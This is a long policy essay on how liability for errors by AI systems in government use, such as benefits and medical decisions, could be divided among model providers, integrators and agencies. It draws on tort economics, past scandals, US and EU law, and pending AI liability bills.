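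In Michigan and Australia, the government that paid was also best able to prevent the harm. Either government could have compared a few hundred averaged incomes with real pay slips before sending any demands. The prospect of paying years later did not make them careful enough, perhaps because the officials who chose the method did not pay personally and the money the governments recovered counted as savings right away.

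Of these cases, Horizon has the worst match between who paid and who could have prevented the harm. British taxpayers have paid for the failures of both the Post Office, which could have stopped prosecuting, and Fujitsu, which was better placed to fix the errors and reveal that its staff could change branch accounts.

Three cases can't establish a general rule, especially since all of them became national scandals. Where nobody exposes the errors, the victims may never get their money back. Experts could also eventually trace the mistakes in these cases to a line of code or a written rule. A person wrongly accused because of a language model's output may find it harder to show whether the provider, the integrator or the agency caused the error, and each of them could use that uncertainty to delay paying.

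## What division of liability gives both sides a reason to be careful?

A company has less reason to avoid mistakes when someone else pays for them, as British taxpayers have for Fujitsu's. Since the 1960s, economists and legal scholars have studied how liability rules affect the care people take. Most of their examples involve drivers, factories and dangerous products, but the reasoning also applies to a provider and an agency that can each prevent part of the same harm.

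### The cheapest way to prevent harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should be fair but should also keep down the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The law can lower that cost by placing liability on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a provider could spend $1,000 on testing to stop its model from confusing yearly and monthly wages, while the agency would need $50,000 of staff time to catch the same mistakes. If the provider is liable for the mistakes, it will do the testing. If the agency is liable, it will spend fifty times as much or let the mistakes happen, unless it can persuade the provider to test.

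Shavell's survey of the economic theory, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), notes that this idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. Often each can only make it less likely, so both may need to take precautions. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, add that "cheapest" combines several questions, such as who can most cheaply reduce the risk, who can most easily cut back on the risky activity and who can best bear a loss. The answer may not be the same party each time.

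Suppose a benefits agency uses a provider's model, and there is a 10 percent chance that the system will wrongly cut off a group of people, costing them $1 million in total. The provider can lower that chance by 4 percentage points by spending $20,000 on better training and testing. The agency can lower it by 3 points by spending $15,000 to have officials check the pay records. Each party either takes care or doesn't, as in *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998).

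| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Provider only | $20,000 | 6% | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Agency only | $15,000 | 7% | $70,000 | $85,000 |
| Both | $35,000 | 3% | $30,000 | $65,000 |

The best result is for both the provider and the agency to take care. Relying on only one of them adds at least $15,000 to the total cost. Neither is the cheapest cost avoider, because each pays $5,000 for every percentage point.

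### Why a fixed split fails

An obvious compromise is to divide damages in fixed shares. For example, a contract could require the provider to pay 60 percent of any judgment and the agency to pay 40 percent, whoever was at fault.

An agency may respond less to a dollar of damages than to a dollar of its ordinary spending. Let *g* stand for how strongly it responds to damages, from 0 if it ignores them to 1 if it treats them like any other expense.

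The provider's care lowers expected damages by $40,000 and costs $20,000, so the provider will take care only if its share is more than half. The agency's care lowers expected damages by $30,000 and costs $15,000, so the agency will take care only if its share multiplied by *g* is more than half. The two shares can't both be more than half, so no fixed split makes both sides careful, even if *g* is 1. With the 60-40 split, the provider takes care, the agency does not, and the total expected cost is $80,000.

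Shavell shows that this problem is general. Each party pays the whole cost of its own care but gets only part of the benefit. To choose the right level of care, each would have to be liable for the full $1 million, which is impossible when they split $1 million in fixed shares.

In *Joint Tortfeasors*, Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) find the same problem when two firms dump waste in one landfill and each pays for the damage in proportion to what it dumped. In their model, each extra barrel does more damage than the last. A firm that dumps one more barrel therefore raises the other firm's bill as well as its own, and both dump too much.

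### Making the careless party pay

Suppose instead that only careless parties pay for the harm. If just one was careless, it pays the full cost, and if both were, they split it equally.

If the agency takes care, the provider can spend $20,000 on care and owe nothing, or skip it and face a 7 percent chance of owing $1 million, an expected cost of $70,000, so it will take care. If the provider takes care, the agency compares the $15,000 cost of taking care with an expected cost of $60,000 times *g* for skipping it, so it will take care as long as *g* is above 0.25. Each party is now liable for the whole harm whenever the other has been careful.

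They are also unlikely to both be careless. If they were, the provider would expect to pay half of $100,000, so it would do better to spend $20,000 on precautions and avoid liability. The agency would then be the only careless party and would be liable for all of the harm.

The rule depends on a careless party owing the full amount. Kornhauser and Revesz compare this with a rule under which each defendant owes only its own share and the victim can't recover a careful party's share. If a court assigned a careless provider only 25 percent of the responsibility because officials made the final decision, the provider's expected cost from carelessness would fall from $70,000 to $17,500, and it would save money by not spending the $20,000 on care.

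### How strongly do damages influence a government?

Nobody has measured *g*. Levinson (2000), in *Making Government Pay*, argued that governments respond to political incentives, not market ones. When a firm pays damages, its owners lose money and can replace the managers. Government damages come from taxpayers, and the officials who caused the harm have a reason to care only if voters do. If most voters like a program that wrongly accuses a few hundred people, paying those people may not make its officials more careful.

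One reply is that paying damages hurts a government politically, because it can't spend the same money on schools or tax cuts. The legal scholar Myriam Gilles replied to the same debate in 2001 that lawsuits also reveal what went wrong and who was at fault. Serkin (2006) had the opposite worry, that local governments are risk averse, so the prospect of one large judgment to compensate property owners may stop them from doing something worthwhile. In the terms of the example, *g* for a small town could even be above 1.

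Much of the evidence comes from lawsuits against the police. In *How Governments Pay*, Schwartz (2016) studied who paid the settlements and judgments against 100 American law enforcement agencies, including 62 of the 70 largest. Half of the agencies contributed something, but at least 60 percent of the largest faced no financial consequences, including some that nominally paid millions. A city may give its police department a separate sum for lawsuits, take back whatever is left, and cover any excess from its general fund. The department then gains nothing from having fewer lawsuits. Individual officers are even better protected. In an earlier study of 81 agencies, Schwartz found that officers personally paid 0.02 percent of the more than $735 million plaintiffs received over six years.

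In 2024, Chicago budgeted $82 million of taxpayers' money for police misconduct lawsuits but had to pay $107.5 million, according to Reason (2025). Schwartz told CBS News that such settlements technically come out of the police department's budget but have no financial impact on the department. When the department needs more money, the city tends to take it from services for its least powerful residents. Ostadan (2024) reports that New York City paid $114.5 million over police misconduct in 2023, nearly double its 2020 total, although the number of settlements fell. Rising payouts do not prove that damages have no effect, because juries may have become more generous, and police behavior might have been worse without the lawsuits.

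Small agencies have more to fear from liability than large ones because they can lose their insurance. Most cities and counties are small and buy liability insurance, and Schwartz found that insurers sometimes demand new agency policies or personnel changes before continuing coverage. Some agencies that did not comply lost their insurance and closed. No insurer could make that threat to a police department the size of New York's or to a federal benefits agency.

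Bird and Shannon (2024), in *The Heat is On*, matched federal civil rights suits against North Carolina police with records of traffic stops. After a new suit, departments that had already faced up to three suits cut monthly stops by 16 percent compared with departments with no history of suits. The reduction was statistically significant only for white drivers. Bird and Shannon found no sign that local politicians cut police budgets after lawsuits, and they argue that departments fear damage to their reputation more than the financial cost.

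The North Carolina results support Gilles's view that lawsuits can influence an agency without costing it money. But an agency can make fewer stops without making better ones. A benefits agency might similarly respond to a lawsuit by flagging fewer people without checking the remaining flags more carefully, and it might avoid flagging the people most likely to hire a lawyer.

None of these studies gives a value for *g*, but it could easily be below 0.25 for a federal agency. Damages won in a suit against the United States usually come from the Treasury's Judgment Fund, a permanent account separate from the agency's own budget. Congress could raise *g* by making agencies repay the fund, as it already does in employment discrimination cases. Schwartz recommends that cities try something similar, and points to Los Angeles County and Kansas City, where law enforcement agencies pay for lawsuits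 from their own budgets and have more to spend if they reduce the cost. But Schwartz concedes that there is too little evidence to say which arrangement works best.

### What immunity does to the example

Immunity for the agency has the same effect as a *g* of zero, so the agency takes no care. The provider still does, because it is the only party the victims can sue and would face an expected bill of $100,000 if it were careless. The total expected cost is $80,000. The victims get nothing, because the agency is immune and the provider was careful.

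If only the provider is immune, it takes no care and saves its $20,000. The agency compares $15,000 with $100,000 times *g* and takes care if *g* is above 0.15. If both are immune, neither takes care.

| Rule | Provider | Agency | Total expected cost | Who bears the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both liable if careless, *g* above 0.25 | Careful | Careful | $65,000 | Victims |
| Agency immune, provider liable if careless | Careful | Careless | $80,000 | Victims |
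| Provider immune, agency liable if careless, *g* above 0.15 | Careless | Careful | $85,000 | Victims |
| Both immune | Careless | Careless | $100,000 | Victims |
| Agency immune, provider liable for all harm | Careful | Careless, unless the provider pays for its care | $80,000, or $65,000 if the provider pays | Provider |

If the agency and the provider are both immune, the total is $35,000 higher than the best possible total, and victims bear all of the harm. This can happen in practice if the discretionary function exception protects the agency and the *Boyle* defense protects the provider.

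### When should a maker pay for what its customers do?

Under the rule in the last row of the table, a careful provider pays for harm caused by an agency's carelessness, which seems unfair. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) explains when such a rule makes sense. Its examples include a lawnmower that flings a stone into a neighbor's eye and a gun used in a murder.

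If customers can pay for the harm they do, Hay and Spier would hold only the customers liable. A customer who expects to pay for harm will use the product carefully and pay extra for a safer one. In the example, an agency with a *g* of 1 that was liable for everything would pay the provider $20,000 for care that saved it $40,000 in expected damages, so the provider would take care even though nobody could sue it.

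This stops working when customers can't pay for all the harm they cause. They are less careful, and they won't pay extra for safety that benefits only strangers, so makers don't provide it. They also buy too much of the product, because its price leaves out part of the harm. Hay and Spier propose that the customer pay as much as it can and the maker pay the rest. The maker then has a reason to design a safer product, and the price rises to include the expected harm, but the customer still takes too little care.

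Although a federal agency has plenty of money, Hay and Spier note that their results would be similar if customers could afford to pay but courts were unlikely to hold them responsible. An immune agency is an extreme case. It would pay nothing, so the provider, which owes whatever the customer doesn't pay, would have to pay all the damages.

Their argument for holding customers liable first depends on two assumptions that don't fit AI models well. The first is that customers can see how safe a product is before they buy it, but an agency buying a language model often can't. The second is that makers can't see or control how customers use the product. That is true of Claude Gov, but a provider that hosts its model can often see how an agency uses it. Both differences make the case for provider liability stronger than it is for lawnmowers.

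Justice Scalia worried in *Boyle* that liable suppliers would charge the government more. In Hay and Spier's model, the higher price is useful. Even an agency that ignores damages has to pay for the AI system from its own budget, so the price may be the only way the cost of the harm affects its decisions. But if an agency undervalues a program's benefits because they go to the public and not to the agency, a higher price could also make it give up a program worth having.

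Hay and Spier leave open how far liability should extend up the supply chain. They ask whether the fertilizer maker, the fuel seller and the truck rental company should all have paid for the Oklahoma City bombing. Shavell would weigh how much a company can reduce the risk against the cost of adding it to the lawsuit. By that test, the provider and the integrator belong in the suit over the benefits system, but a cloud company that only supplies the computers usually does not.

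### Paying the agency to be careful

If the agency is immune and the provider is liable for all the harm, a careful provider still expects to pay $60,000 in damages. If the agency also took care, the provider would expect to pay only $30,000. The agency's care is therefore worth up to $30,000 to the provider and costs the agency $15,000.

The provider and the agency could agree that officials will open the pay record before stopping anyone's payments, in return for $20,000 off the price of the system. The agency would gain $5,000 and the provider $10,000. Both would take care, and the total expected cost would be $65,000, although no court could make the agency pay anything. This fits Shavell's finding that two parties who act together choose the right amount of care even under strict liability, because together they face the whole cost.

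The bargain works only if the provider is liable even when it was careful, because otherwise a careful provider would have no reason to spend money on making the agency more careful. Strict liability for the provider therefore has an advantage that exists only when the agency is immune from suit.

The provider also needs to know whether the agency keeps its promise. A provider that hosts the model might require officials to open the record on screen before the system will stop a payment. One that can't see how the agency uses its model would need another method, such as the right to have an independent auditor check a sample of files.

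A ban on usage conditions can prevent the bargain. If an "any lawful use" clause means that the agency may act on the model's output in any way the law allows, the provider can't insist that officials open the record. The provider's expected damages stay at $60,000 and the total expected cost goes back up to $80,000. An agency that values the system at $70,000 would buy it at $65,000 but not at $80,000.

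The government could do less damage with a narrower clause that stops a provider from deciding which programs may use the model but still commits the government to checking the output. Without that commitment, an immune agency in this example has no reason to be careful. The simplest remedy would be for the government to accept liability for the agency's carelessness.

### Where real cases are harder

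Courts often can't tell whose carelessness caused the harm. If both parties in the example are careless, the chance of harm is 10 percent. The provider's care would have lowered it by 4 percentage points and the agency's by 3. So when harm happens, there is a 40 percent chance that the provider's carelessness caused it and a 30 percent chance that the agency's did. Shavell explains that courts traditionally require a probability above 50 percent to hold a party liable. With no other evidence, neither party would pay, so neither would have a reason to take care.

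An alternative is *proportional liability*, under which each party pays according to the probability that it caused the harm. A careless provider would then expect to pay $40,000, enough to make it spend $20,000 on care. A careless agency would expect to pay $30,000, so it would take care only if *g* were above 0.5. Good records could avoid this problem by showing what happened in a particular case. In the original benefits example, a log of what the integrator's software sent to the model would show that the pay period was missing.

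Courts also make mistakes about who was careful. If they wrongly find a careful provider careless in one case out of five, the provider expects to pay $6,000 even when both parties take care. It would be willing to spend $5,000 on paperwork that proved its care to a judge, even if the paperwork protected nobody. Failing to notice carelessness can make an agency stop taking care. With a *g* of 0.4, a careless agency feels an expected cost of $24,000, more than the $15,000 that care costs. If courts miss half of all carelessness, that falls to $12,000, which is less than the cost of care.

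Strict liability avoids mistakes of this kind because a court doesn't have to judge whether the provider was careful. This is a considerable advantage with AI models, since few judges could say whether a company chose its training data carefully enough.

Many victims never sue, and most of the people MiDAS affected got nothing from Michigan's settlement. If only a quarter of the harm in the example led to a judgment, a provider's expected bill for carelessness would fall from $70,000 to $17,500, and the provider would stop taking care. Shavell proposes raising the damages to make up for the missing cases, here by multiplying them by four. The FTCA's ban on punitive damages would probably prevent this in a suit against the federal government.

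A small company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose an integrator with $400,000 in assets replaces the provider in the example, and the agency is immune. If the integrator is liable for all harm, being careless has an expected cost of $40,000, because it can't lose more than it has. Taking care would cost $20,000 and leave $24,000 in expected damages, a total of $44,000, so the integrator does better to be careless. If it were liable only for carelessness, it would take care, since spending $20,000 would free it from liability. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, in which making one party pay for another that can't pay leads the first to act as if it had nothing to lose either. Possible solutions include requiring the integrator to buy insurance and letting victims also sue the provider, which usually has more money.

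Liability could also drive providers or customers out of the market. In an example from Hay and Spier, a product costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine percent of buyers do no harm and value it at $12.99, while the other 1 percent each do $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. No buyer could pay for the harm. If the maker has to pay, it must add the average harm of $3 to every sale, which raises the price to $13, one cent more than the harmless buyers will pay. They leave, and the price for the remaining buyers rises to $310.

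This happens because the maker can't tell its customers apart. But an AI provider usually knows whether it is selling to a parks department that summarizes public comments or to an agency that stops people's benefits, and it can charge the second one more. An "any lawful use" clause makes this harder, because the provider has to set a price without knowing what the agency will do with the model. Hay and Spier also warn that sympathetic juries might award more than even careful pricing could cover.

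### Harm that nobody caused by carelessness

Even if the provider and the agency both take care, there is still a 3 percent chance of $1 million in harm. Under a fault rule, the victims bear all of that harm. Someone who loses their home because of an error that no reasonable precaution would have caught gets no compensation, just like someone harmed by an immune agency.

Carbonara and colleagues explain that sharing losses need not make people less careful if only careful parties share them, because anyone who is careless still pays in full. Economists had long thought that sharing would reduce care. The paper is about an injurer and a victim, but the same reasoning works for the provider and the agency. If the provider also had to pay whenever both had been careful, being careful would cost it $50,000, which is still less than the $70,000 it would expect to pay if it alone were careless.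 The agency would still take care if *g* were above 0.25. If the two instead split the harm equally when both had been careful, *g* would have to be above one third.

Making the provider pay also affects whether the agency uses the system at all. Shavell (1980) explains in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that under a negligence rule, people who take enough care can still engage in a risky activity too often, because they don't pay for the harm that remains. Suppose the benefits system saves the agency $50,000 in staff time. Under this rule, the system costs the provider and the agency only the $35,000 they spend on care, so the agency buys it, even though it is also expected to do $30,000 of harm to the people it flags. If the provider had to pay for that harm and included it in the price, the system would cost the agency $65,000 in total, and the agency would do better to keep reading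 the files by hand.

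## Which existing or proposed laws could serve as a model?

A company that has to pay for more harm may raise its price or refuse to sell to the government. Congress has dealt with that problem for missiles, nuclear power and vaccines, and each time it protected the suppliers. The arrangements differed in what suppliers had to do in return and in who paid the victims.

### Open-ended promises for dangerous work

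Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, is the main exception to the rule against open-ended indemnities. If a contract serves national defense and carries a risk that the government defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear", a department's most senior officials can promise to cover deaths, injuries and property damage from that risk. The contractor's insurance pays first, and the government pays the rest, without limit. If a contractor with $100 million of insurance lost a $150 million case, the government would pay $50 million.

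This law gives victims no new claim. They still have to win in court, where the contractor can raise the *Boyle* defense. But an indemnity can make the government pay indirectly for harm to people who can't sue it. During the Iraq war, the Army indemnified KBR, a company repairing Iraqi oil facilities. *Feres* barred soldiers from suing the Army over a toxic chemical at one of the sites, but in 2012 an Oregon jury ordered KBR to pay 12 of them $85 million. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the case had too little connection with Oregon. If the award had survived, KBR could have asked the Army to reimburse it.

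A system that helps select military targets might qualify for this protection. The benefits system almost certainly would not, because recovering overpayments is not defense work, and the standard clause doesn't cover an outsider's purely financial losses anyway.

A contractor has less reason to be careful if the government has promised to cover claims against it. Under the standard clause, the government covers outsiders' claims even if the contractor's top executives caused the harm through willful misconduct. Defenders can reply that no insurer would cover these risks and that the government can define them narrowly. For example, a contract could cover a model's mistakes in identifying vehicles through smoke, but not harm caused by the contractor skipping a test it had promised to run.

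### A liability cap for anti-terrorism products

After the September 11, 2001, attacks, companies feared that liability for another attack could bankrupt the maker of a scanner that missed a bomb. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) limit the liability of companies that sell anti-terrorism technology the department has reviewed.

A DHS *designation* caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance DHS requires it to carry, and rules out punitive damages. If DHS requires $25 million of insurance and an attack causes $200 million of harm, victims can get at most $25 million from the seller. A *certification* requires a closer review of the product's safety and adds a presumption that the seller has the government contractor defense. Victims can overcome the presumption only by proving fraud or willful misconduct in what the seller told DHS. Unlike the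 defense in *Boyle*, this protection does not require an official to have ordered the design, and it also applies to sales to private buyers such as stadiums.

The SAFETY Act limits the liability of companies that sell anti-terrorism technology designated by the Department of Homeland Security. Designated AI products include ZeroEyes' software, which looks for guns in camera footage, and Evolv's weapons scanners. The protection applies only to claims arising from an act that the Secretary of Homeland Security determines to be terrorism. If a false alarm led police to injure an innocent student, ordinary liability law would apply.

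Evolv's history raises doubts about how much buyers can learn from a DHS review. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused the company of exaggerating what its scanners could detect, after a student got a seven-inch knife past one and stabbed a classmate, and Evolv settled. The Act's supporters can answer that a seller must at least show DHS evidence that its product works, whereas nobody has to review an ordinary commercial model before an agency buys it. But the Act gives the buyer no new reason to be careful, and courts have hardly tested its protections.

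### Shared funds for nuclear accidents and vaccines

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the US nuclear industry pay for accidents collectively. The owner of a large reactor site buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the total is roughly $16 billion. The same coverage applies to anyone who is liable, including the reactor's designer. The Act caps liability at that total, although Congress has promised to consider further help after a larger disaster. In 2024, Congress extended the Act until 2065.

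For the worst accidents, the government can require everyone covered to waive certain defenses, including lack of fault and governmental immunity. Few American laws remove both defenses at once. Regulators declined to put the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in this category, so the waivers did not apply.

The Energy Department also indemnifies its own nuclear contractors up to a similar total, which makes this part of the Act the closest parallel to an agency's contract with an AI provider. The department can fine those contractors for breaking safety rules, so they have a reason to be careful even though it covers their liability.

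The cap on the nuclear industry's liability amounts to a subsidy, since the industry would pay for only 16 percent of the damage from a $100 billion accident. But no single plant owner could pay $100 billion either, and owners have reason to watch one another because each may have to pay for another's accident. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up an institute that inspects its members' plants. A similar fund for AI would suit a rare disaster better than thousands of small mistakes in benefits files. A provider that sells only to parks departments would also object to paying for a rival's errors at a benefits agency.

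Vaccines are closer to the benefits example because the injuries are individual and usually hard to trace. In the early 1980s, two of the three American makers of a whooping cough vaccine stopped selling it because of lawsuits. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Congress responded in 1986 with the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease prevented. An injured person applies to a federal court's special master, a kind of judge, and doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. The program pays medical costs and lost earnings, but no more than $250,000 for pain and suffering. It has paid over $4 billion, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025),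 a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

People who reject the vaccine compensation program's decision can still sue the manufacturer, but in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court held that they can't claim the vaccine's design was defective. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that nobody would then make manufacturers improve their designs. The majority answered that federal regulators monitor vaccine safety and that the compensation program helps detect problems. That answer would be much weaker for AI, because no American regulator approves an AI system for benefits decisions before an agency buys it.

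### Europe divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act instead sets out what each party must do before any harm occurs. It classifies as *high-risk* the systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, so the benefits system would fall under the Act's strictest rules short of a ban.

In the Act, the "provider" is the company that supplies the finished high-risk system, which in the benefits example would usually be the integrator. The provider has to manage risks, test the system's accuracy, build in logging, write instructions for the agency, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The company that trained the underlying model has lighter duties, including giving integrators documentation about what the model can and can't do. That documentation should make the accountability horizon described by Cobbe and colleagues less of an obstacle.

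The agency must follow the instructions and monitor the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An official who has 48 seconds per flag hardly has enough support. The agency must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them. Before first using the system, a public agency must assess who might be harmed, how officials will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. An agency that starts using an ordinary chatbot to decide who gets benefits may take on the supplier's duties too, because it has turned a general tool into a high-risk one.

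None of this applies to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A European army could buy a system like Maven without making any of these assessments.

The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as benefits decisions, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The original Act gave older systems intended for public authorities until August 2, 2030. Regulators have begun enforcing other parts of the Act, such as the rules on labeling AI-generated content, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

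The Act's biggest weakness for victims is that it gives them no right to compensation. Regulators can fine companies, but each country decides whether regulators can fine its public agencies. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The Act's rules may still help victims who sue under other laws. The logs might show what the model received, and an agency that never did its assessment would struggle to argue that it had been careful.

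### Who compensates Europeans?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, which settles a question American courts are still debating. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it took care, and its liability has no cap.

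If a patient can't explain how a complicated system failed, a court can order the company to disclose evidence and may presume that the product was defective or caused the injury. The court must presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of the AI Act could help a patient win compensation.

If the integrator and the model provider are both liable, the patient can collect the full amount from either, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other under national law. An official's carelessness doesn't reduce what the companies owe the patient. If a defective model marks a stroke message as routine and a nurse also misses it, the patient can still collect the full amount from the integrator. The directive also stops companies from using contracts to limit what they owe victims, although an integrator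 can agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software supplier.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would help the stroke patient but not someone whose benefits stopped. It also doesn't make an agency liable merely for using a defective product.

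National laws must fill these gaps, and they vary. In France, a public hospital can be liable for an injury from defective equipment even if its staff did nothing wrong. *Centre hospitalier universitaire de Besançon v. Dutrueux* (2011) concerned a 13-year-old burned by a heated mattress during surgery. The EU's highest court allowed France to keep this rule alongside the earlier directive, as long as the manufacturer could also be held liable. In Germany, if an official was merely negligent, the state generally owes nothing when the victim can get compensation elsewhere. A German agency could therefore avoid liability for negligence if the victim can get compensation from the software company, but a French hospital could not.

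EU data protection law gives the benefits recipient another way to seek compensation. Anyone harmed by a violation can claim, including for financial losses, and the law covers public agencies. In 2023 the EU's highest court applied this rule to Bulgaria's tax agency after hackers stole millions of people's data. The court put the burden of proving that security was adequate on the agency. An agency that cut off benefits because its records wrongly described someone's wages might face a similar claim.

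A fair criticism of the European approach is that victims must combine three or four laws, one of which differs by country. But a European benefits recipient has at least one claim against the agency itself, while an American recipient may have none.

### Bills that would make AI companies liable

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue AI developers for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. Developers would also be liable for selling a product with an unreasonably dangerous defect, however careful they had been. Courts are unlikely to impose this strict liability on AI makers under current law, the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios.

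The bill counts financial injury as harm, so it could help the benefits recipient as well as the patient. Both the provider and the integrator would probably be "developers", since each designs a system for someone else to use. The bill doesn't cap what they would owe. It also voids contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, so an integrator might be able to recover more from the provider than the usual cap of one year's fees.

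The *Boyle* defense might not protect these companies, because it displaces state law and the new claim would come from federal law. They would probably ask courts to read a similar defense into the statute. They could still try the *Yearsley* defense, which contractors such as GEO have also raised against federal claims.

The bill does much less about agencies. It defines a "person" to include any government entity, but a "deployer" is only someone who uses a system for personal or commercial purposes or offers it for use by a third party. An agency that uses AI to check its own files for overpayments probably isn't a deployer, but one that offers the public a chatbot might be.

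That agency would claim sovereign immunity, and the U.S. Senate bill *S. 2937* (2025) contains no separate waiver. The bill's definition of "person" might be enough to waive immunity, though. In *Department of Agriculture v. Kirtz* (2024), a man sued a federal agency for reporting that he was behind on a loan he had repaid. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because a credit-reporting statute allowed suits against any "person" and defined that word to include government agencies.

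Under the bill, even an agency that counted as a deployer would not have to pay for ordinary carelessness. A deployer is liable if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, or if the developer can't be made to pay for the harm, for example because it is bankrupt. Setting a quota of 600 flags a day is neither a modification nor an intentional misuse.

AI companies object to being held liable for what their customers do. Anthropic warned that making developers solely responsible for all harms could hinder progress, and Salesforce, a business software company, argued that customers decide how to use its tools. Both were commenting on a federal inquiry described in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA. The bill partly addresses these objections, because a developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused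 solely by a customer's substantial modification. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, adds that the bill only holds companies accountable for their own choices and doesn't tell them which steps to take. The bill does less to address the National Law Review's concern that it would be unfair to apply it to harm that happened before it became law.

The bill had not moved beyond introduction by August 3, 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, and Durbin is retiring.

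In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft Trump America AI Act that would likewise treat customers as developers if they substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Neither draft had been introduced as a bill when these articles were published.

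Hawley has also introduced a bill with Senator Chris Murphy on hacking by AI agents, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), so the bill comes closer to dividing responsibility by fault. But it covers only hacking, and recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. At a hearing, several of Hawley's fellow Republicans worried that new rules would help China catch up. Hawley replied that whoever recklessly makes a product that shuts down a hospital should be responsible for it.

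Senate negotiators were discussing a broader bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). How much the bill would help victims depends on what counts as a state AI law. If the override reached ordinary injury suits, it could remove the recipient's best claim against the integrator.

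### Protection in return for openness

Haykel explains that the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would make AI developers immune from suits over a product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or engineer, used it. The professional would be responsible for the result. To qualify, a developer would have to publish and maintain documentation of the product's training data, limits and known failures. A developer that acted recklessly or fraudulently would lose its immunity.

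The bill probably wouldn't affect the benefits recipient, because benefits officials usually don't hold a professional license, but it could affect the patient at a veterans' hospital. If a doctor there relied on the model, the patient could still bring a malpractice claim against the government under the FTCA. But if the doctor had acted reasonably and the model was badly designed, the patient might get nothing from either the government or the developer.

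The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), replies that the bill is not "blanket immunity", because professionals keep their duty to check the output and developers must disclose what they know. This answer is reasonable if the disclosures let a doctor catch the error, but poor if the doctor has 48 seconds or the disclosures are as vague as many of those in the AI FactSheet study. In August, Steptoe listed this bill, too, as only introduced, and Lummis is leaving the Senate.

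A California bill, SB 813, would instead have rewarded developers for audits. Private organizations approved by the state attorney general would have certified developers, giving them a defense against suits over injuries and property damage. The bill appears to have stalled. Haykel worried that these organizations would compete for clients by being lenient, and that a model could change enough within months to make its audit outdated. NTIA quotes a commenter in the Commerce Department inquiry who called the wider risk "liability-washing", in which companies commission audits to avoid responsibility.

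Haykel suggests giving audited companies something narrower than full immunity, either a cap on damages or immunity only from claims by their own customers. The second option would suit government contracts well. The agency agreed to use the system and could give up its claims against the provider, while the recipient, who never agreed to its use, could still sue.

A law can also require audits without offering a reward for them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Steptoe. However, the act concerns catastrophic risks, so it would not cover errors such as a misread wage.

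### What Congress could do about war

In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service described how Congress could respond to the *Hencely* decision. Congress could leave the matter to the courts, or it could overrule the decision and protect contractors even when they break their contracts. It could also protect only contractors that follow specific government commands, or rule out the combat defense for contractors altogether. These are options, not bills. All of them concern contractors, and none would let a victim sue the military.

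Protecting every contractor would keep state injury law out of combat operations, as Justice Alito thought the Constitution requires. It would also spare commanders from testifying and make companies more willing to work in war zones. But a soldier in Hencely's position would have no one to sue, and a contractor could ignore the military's safety rules without paying the people it hurt. Protecting only contractors that follow commands would avoid both problems, although suppliers would complain that the military rarely gives specific commands about software. Suppliers could ask for such commands, and an officer who has to write one may notice the danger.

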